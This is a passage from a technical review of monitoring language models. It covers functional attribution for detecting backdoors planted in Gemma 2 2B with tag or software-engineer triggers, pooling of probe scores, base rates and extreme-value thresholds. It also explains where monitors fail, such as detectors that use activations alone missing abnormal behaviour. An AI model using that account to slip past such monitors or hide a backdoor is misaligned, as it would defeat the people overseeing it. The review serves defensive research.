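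The detectors also did poorly when the trusted set was a poor match for normal use. In one set of science questions, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The detectors averaged 0.524 on Mistral, perhaps because a hard question that the model answered properly looked about as unfamiliar as one it answered by the faulty rule.

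On questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, the quantum entropy score still reached 0.926 on Mistral. This supports using activations to detect failures, because nobody could find those cases by checking the answers. But no detector worked across all models and tasks, so Johnston and colleagues consider the methods suitable at most for low-stakes use.

### Scoring an output by how well trusted examples explain it

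*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that uses a network's weights and does not need to measure activations. If two inputs rely on the same internal mechanisms, a small change to the weights that worsens the network's performance on one should also worsen it on the other.

Their method runs in three steps. It starts from the trained weights and takes many small, noisy steps that stay close to them. After each step, it records the network's loss on every trusted example and on the test input. Nobody knows the correct label of the test input, so the method uses the network's own original answer $\hat y$ as the label. Finally, it averages the correlations between the two series of losses:

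$$s(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i;w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w)\big)$$

Here $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the trusted examples and $w$ runs over the sampled weights. A low $s(x)$ means the trusted examples do not explain the output, so the detector flags it.

Backdoored inputs should get low scores because a backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact. Changes to the weights that a backdoor depends on must therefore have little effect on normal inputs. To a first approximation, the covariance between two losses is

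$$g(z)^\top(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}g(x)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, $H$ is the curvature of the loss on normal examples, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how far the steps wander. If normal inputs have their gradients mostly in directions of high curvature and backdoored inputs have theirs in flat directions, this product is close to zero. Keenan and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a small network trained on handwritten digits, but not in a large one.

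They use the correlation rather than the covariance because anomalous inputs tend to have losses that vary widely when the weights change, and this variation would dominate a covariance. But discarding scale also loses useful information. On images, their best score for judging one input at a time used a measure of agreement that falls when two series differ in mean or spread.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers that had been given backdoors by poisoning 5% of their training images. They scored each defence by taking the reduction in the backdoor's success rate, subtracting any loss of ordinary accuracy, adding 1 and dividing by 2, so doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. Over 25 combinations of dataset and attack, their best online score averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for the best of seven earlier defences. With only 0.1% of the training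 images poisoned, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. They chose the detection threshold that gave the highest score in each case, which a defender without labelled attacks could not do.

The advantage was larger on language models. Gemma 2 2B was fine-tuned to respond with a fixed hostile sentence when a certain tag appeared in the prompt or, in a harder version, when a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer.

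| Backdoor in Gemma 2 2B | Mahalanobis distance | With activations scaled to length 1 | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |

Distance from the normal activations hardly helped, possibly because a biography of a software engineer is an ordinary text. Models can behave abnormally while their activations look normal, and a detector that relies on activations alone will miss these cases.

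These AUROC values come from 313 normal and 313 backdoored prompts, after the researchers excluded prompts on which the model did not behave as intended. With 313 normal prompts, the smallest measurable false-alarm rate above zero is 0.3%. Planted backdoors may also be easier to find than failures that arise on their own. On a standard benchmark of unfamiliar images, a task closer to ordinary outlier detection, the method was competitive, but its AUROC of 86.5% was below the 90.6% of a simple nearest-neighbour detector.

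Functional attribution is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. Methods that use activations took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector on all inputs and using functional attribution only on those it flags.

Contamination of the trusted set did limited damage. In a test on one image backdoor, the AUROC of the average correlation fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when images with the same trigger made up 5% of the set. A version that averages within each class and takes the highest class average started out better, at 0.997, but fell further, to 0.878. The network predicts the same label for all the poisoned images, so if the classes follow its predictions, these images would make up about a third of one class. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect, since they rely on a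 different mechanism.

### From token scores to one score per text

An activation detector gives a 1,000-token text 1,000 scores, and how these are combined affects whether it catches a single extreme token. Suppose one token scores 50 and the rest average 1, varying independently with a standard deviation of 1. The extreme token raises the mean to about 1.05. Since the mean over a text has a standard deviation of about 0.03, this is a shift of only about 1.5 standard deviations. The maximum is 50, far above the normal scores, so taking the maximum makes the token easy to detect.

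The maximum pays for this in false alarms. If each normal token has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 1,000 does so is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

and the detector flags 63% of normal texts. To flag only 1% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 per token. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar scores, so real false alarms come in clusters and affect fewer texts than this calculation suggests.

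Averaging scores over short windows and taking the highest average is a compromise between the mean over the whole text and the maximum over single tokens. Ten consecutive tokens that score 5 raise the text's mean only to 1.04, but a ten-token window that covers them has an average of 5. If the noise is independent across tokens, that average is more than 12 standard deviations above normal, while each token alone is only 4 above. A lone token that scores 5 raises its window's average only to 1.4, which is easy to miss. Window averages therefore suit failures that last for several tokens, and the single-token maximum suits isolated ones.

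Most evidence about pooling comes from activation probes. A probe is a small classifier that developers train on activations from labelled examples of a behaviour, so unlike an anomaly detector it needs examples of what it should find. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of ordinary computer code.

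| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Maximum of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over a 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The mean and the running average use the same kind of linear probe, and the weighted average and the maximum use the same kind of attention probe, so the differences within each pair come mainly from pooling. In both pairs, averaging over the whole prompt missed nearly all the attacks, while taking a maximum found them but raised many false alarms. If tokens were independent, a false-alarm rate of one in a million per token would flag 59% of normal prompts that are 900,000 tokens long. The window average, which also weights tokens within each window, avoided both problems, and Kramár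 and colleagues chose it for their further experiments. Training on long prompts gave similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much. Their findings informed the misuse probes that Google runs in Gemini.

Anthropic's monitors also smooth the scores. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) averages a probe's output over 16 tokens during training, because a single token with a spuriously high activation could otherwise flag a whole conversation. In deployment, a running average that needs less memory replaces the window. Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%.

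Smoothing does not help with every behaviour. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six pooling rules on Llama 3.3 70B for detecting conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The plain mean and two kinds of weighted average did best. The last token alone did consistently badly, and the maximum and the window average came close to the best only on one set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes usually depend on the whole conversation, so a rule that relies on a few tokens discards the context.

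The rule also has to match how the probe was trained. In 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fitted directions to the last token of each text and reported that taking the maximum over all tokens gave a lower AUROC than using the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. The experiment did not include directions fitted to every token, so this result does not count against the maximum in general.

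Some researchers pool the activations instead of the scores, taking the highest value of each coordinate across tokens. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looks for environmental, social and governance topics in text, this worked best for two topics and using the last token worked best for the third. The paper warns that the maximum is more sensitive to outliers. Massive activations could cause this problem in LLaMA2-7B, where the highest value of the largest dimension would be about 2,500 in every text, whatever its topic. An analyst would have to leave out both the first token and the first full stop or line break, because both have massive activations in that model.

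### Base rates

Suppose one input in 100,000 is a failure, and a detector catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal inputs. Ten million inputs contain 100 failures, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 99,999 normal inputs, so only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine. In general, if failures make up a share $\pi$ of inputs, and the detector flags a share $t$ of failures and a share $f$ of normal inputs, the share of genuine alarms is

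$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

Catching every failure would hardly change the share of alarms that are genuine. For that share to reach half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 105,000.

Published test sets usually hide this problem because they contain as many positive cases as negative ones. On such a set, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be genuine. McKenzie and colleagues used balanced sets, but they also report the share of high-stakes conversations caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. Their best probe caught 43%, and the best language model they used as a monitor caught 55%. They conclude that neither could act alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

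An AUROC gives little idea of how well a detector performs at low false-alarm rates. If normal and anomalous scores were both Gaussian with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.936, the best average on the quirky Mistral models, would catch 43% of anomalies at a 1% false-alarm rate. A detector with an AUROC of 0.791, the best average on Llama, would catch 12%. Real scores need not be Gaussian, so anyone who plans to use a detector has to measure its detection rate at low false-alarm rates directly.

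The usual remedy is to add a second check. If every alarm in the example went to a second detector with the same error rates and independent errors, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 failures and about 1,000 of the 99,999 false alarms, so one in 12 of the remaining alarms would be genuine. The second detector can be slow because it runs on only 1% of the inputs. Functional attribution takes 12 seconds per input, so one graphics processor would need about two weeks for the flagged inputs and nearly four years for all ten million.

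The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the detectors make independent errors. If a second detector wrongly flags the same normal inputs as the first, it will confirm the false alarms. The activation-based detectors tested on quirky models tended to do well and badly on the same datasets, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they share many errors. Cunningham and colleagues checked the overlap between detectors more directly and found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the classifier was more accurate than using either alone.

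Because failures are rare, developers also have few examples to learn from. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten positive examples. Using many normal examples, rather than only as many as the positive ones, raised the share of positives caught at a 1% false alarm rate by about 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonest answers. Adding one example written by a language model for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding ten or twenty for each real one made the probes worse, probably because the probes learned the style of the artificial examples.

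### Setting thresholds from the extremes

A threshold with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 is hard to find by counting flagged examples. Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold that flags a fixed share of the trusted set, such as 5%. With 313 trusted prompts this works for 5%, but it cannot work for 0.001%, because the set is unlikely to contain a prompt that unusual. Extreme-value theory offers a way to extrapolate. For many distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high cutoff approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution.

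The peaks-over-threshold method makes use of this. The analyst picks a cutoff $u$ that a share $p_u$ of normal scores exceeds, and fits the curve to the excesses. The fit gives a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$, and the threshold for a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ is

$$T=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\Big[\Big(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\Big)^{\xi}-1\Big]$$

If $\xi$ is positive, the tail is heavy. If it is zero, the tail falls exponentially and the formula becomes $T=u+\sigma\log(p_u/\alpha)$. If it is negative, the scores have an upper limit.

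Suppose an analyst has 10,000 normal scores, of which the top 2% (200 scores) exceed 10, and the fitted scale is 2. The shape matters little for a threshold near the data and a great deal for one far beyond them:

| Shape $\xi$ | Threshold for 1 in 100 | Threshold for 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 11.3 | 17.8 |
| 0 | 11.4 | 25.2 |
| 0.2 | 11.5 | 45.7 |

When the shape is near zero, its standard error is roughly one over the square root of the number of excesses, or 0.07 for 200 excesses and 0.18 for 30. With only 30 excesses, all three rows would be plausible.

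Published applications mostly set thresholds at rates close to those the data can measure directly. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the top 2% of scores, requires at least 30 excesses and aims for a rate of 1%, which it describes as a target, not a guarantee. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), on monitoring data streams for contamination, notes that the method can in principle reach rates below one in $N$ from $N$ normal scores, but tests it only at one in 100 and one in 1,000. Neither paper gives much support for a threshold at one in 100,000.

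The extrapolation also assumes that the scores come from one stable distribution. If users start asking about new subjects, the tail can change while the threshold stays the same. Mixing different populations of scores causes another error. Suppose a detector scores every token, and the first token of each 1,000-token text gets an enormous score because of its massive activation. First tokens are 0.1% of all tokens but 5% of the top 2%, so the fitted tail is very heavy and the threshold is far too high for the other tokens. Fitting the first-token scores separately avoids this.

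Unnoticed failures among the supposedly normal scores raise the threshold too, which is another form of masking. Robust fitting is of limited help, because it gives little weight to extreme values, which are the only data a tail fit uses. The analyst has to inspect the highest scores and decide which are normal.

Besides peaks over threshold, *FourStat* (2026) describes a related method that divides the scores into blocks and fits a distribution to the highest score in each block. This method suits detectors that take a maximum over tokens, since each text is then a block, provided the texts have similar lengths. If the tail is exponential with scale $\sigma$, making a text a thousand times longer raises its typical maximum by $\sigma\log 1000$, or about $6.9\sigma$. A threshold chosen on short prompts is therefore too low for very long ones, which is consistent with the high false-alarm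 rates Kramár and colleagues found when they used a maximum.

### Estimating how often a rare failure will occur

The base-rate calculation needs $\pi$, the share of inputs that lead to a failure, and a developer may never have seen one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate it by extrapolating from near misses. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that produced a harmless answer may still have a small probability $p$ of producing a harmful one. The researchers measure $p$ for each query in a small test and convert it into the score

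$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

They assume that, at high values of $\psi$, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ falls linearly with $\psi$, as in the tail of a Gumbel distribution, a standard extreme-value distribution. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p$ for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose that, in a test with 1,000 queries, the top 1% have a $p$ of at least one in a million and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. The factor is then two thirds. Applying it again gives a $p$ of about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000, even though the test itself probably produced no failures.

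Jones and colleagues tried this on four Claude models with automatically written queries asking how to make dangerous substances. They used tests with 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest $p$ among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They compared it with a forecast from a Gaussian fitted to all the scores. Ordinary queries determine the Gaussian's mean and spread, and therefore the extremes it predicts. The Gaussian forecast was too low 72% of the time, and the tail forecast only 34% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

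The method fits a straight line to only ten scores, and the researchers acknowledge that the forecast varies with which queries are in the test. A small test may also not reach the part of the tail where the scores follow a straight line. The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the test contained, and someone has to define the behaviour precisely enough to measure its probability. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute but only approximates the probability of useful harmful instructions. If nobody has thought to describe a failure, its $p$ can't be measured and its base rate stays unknown.
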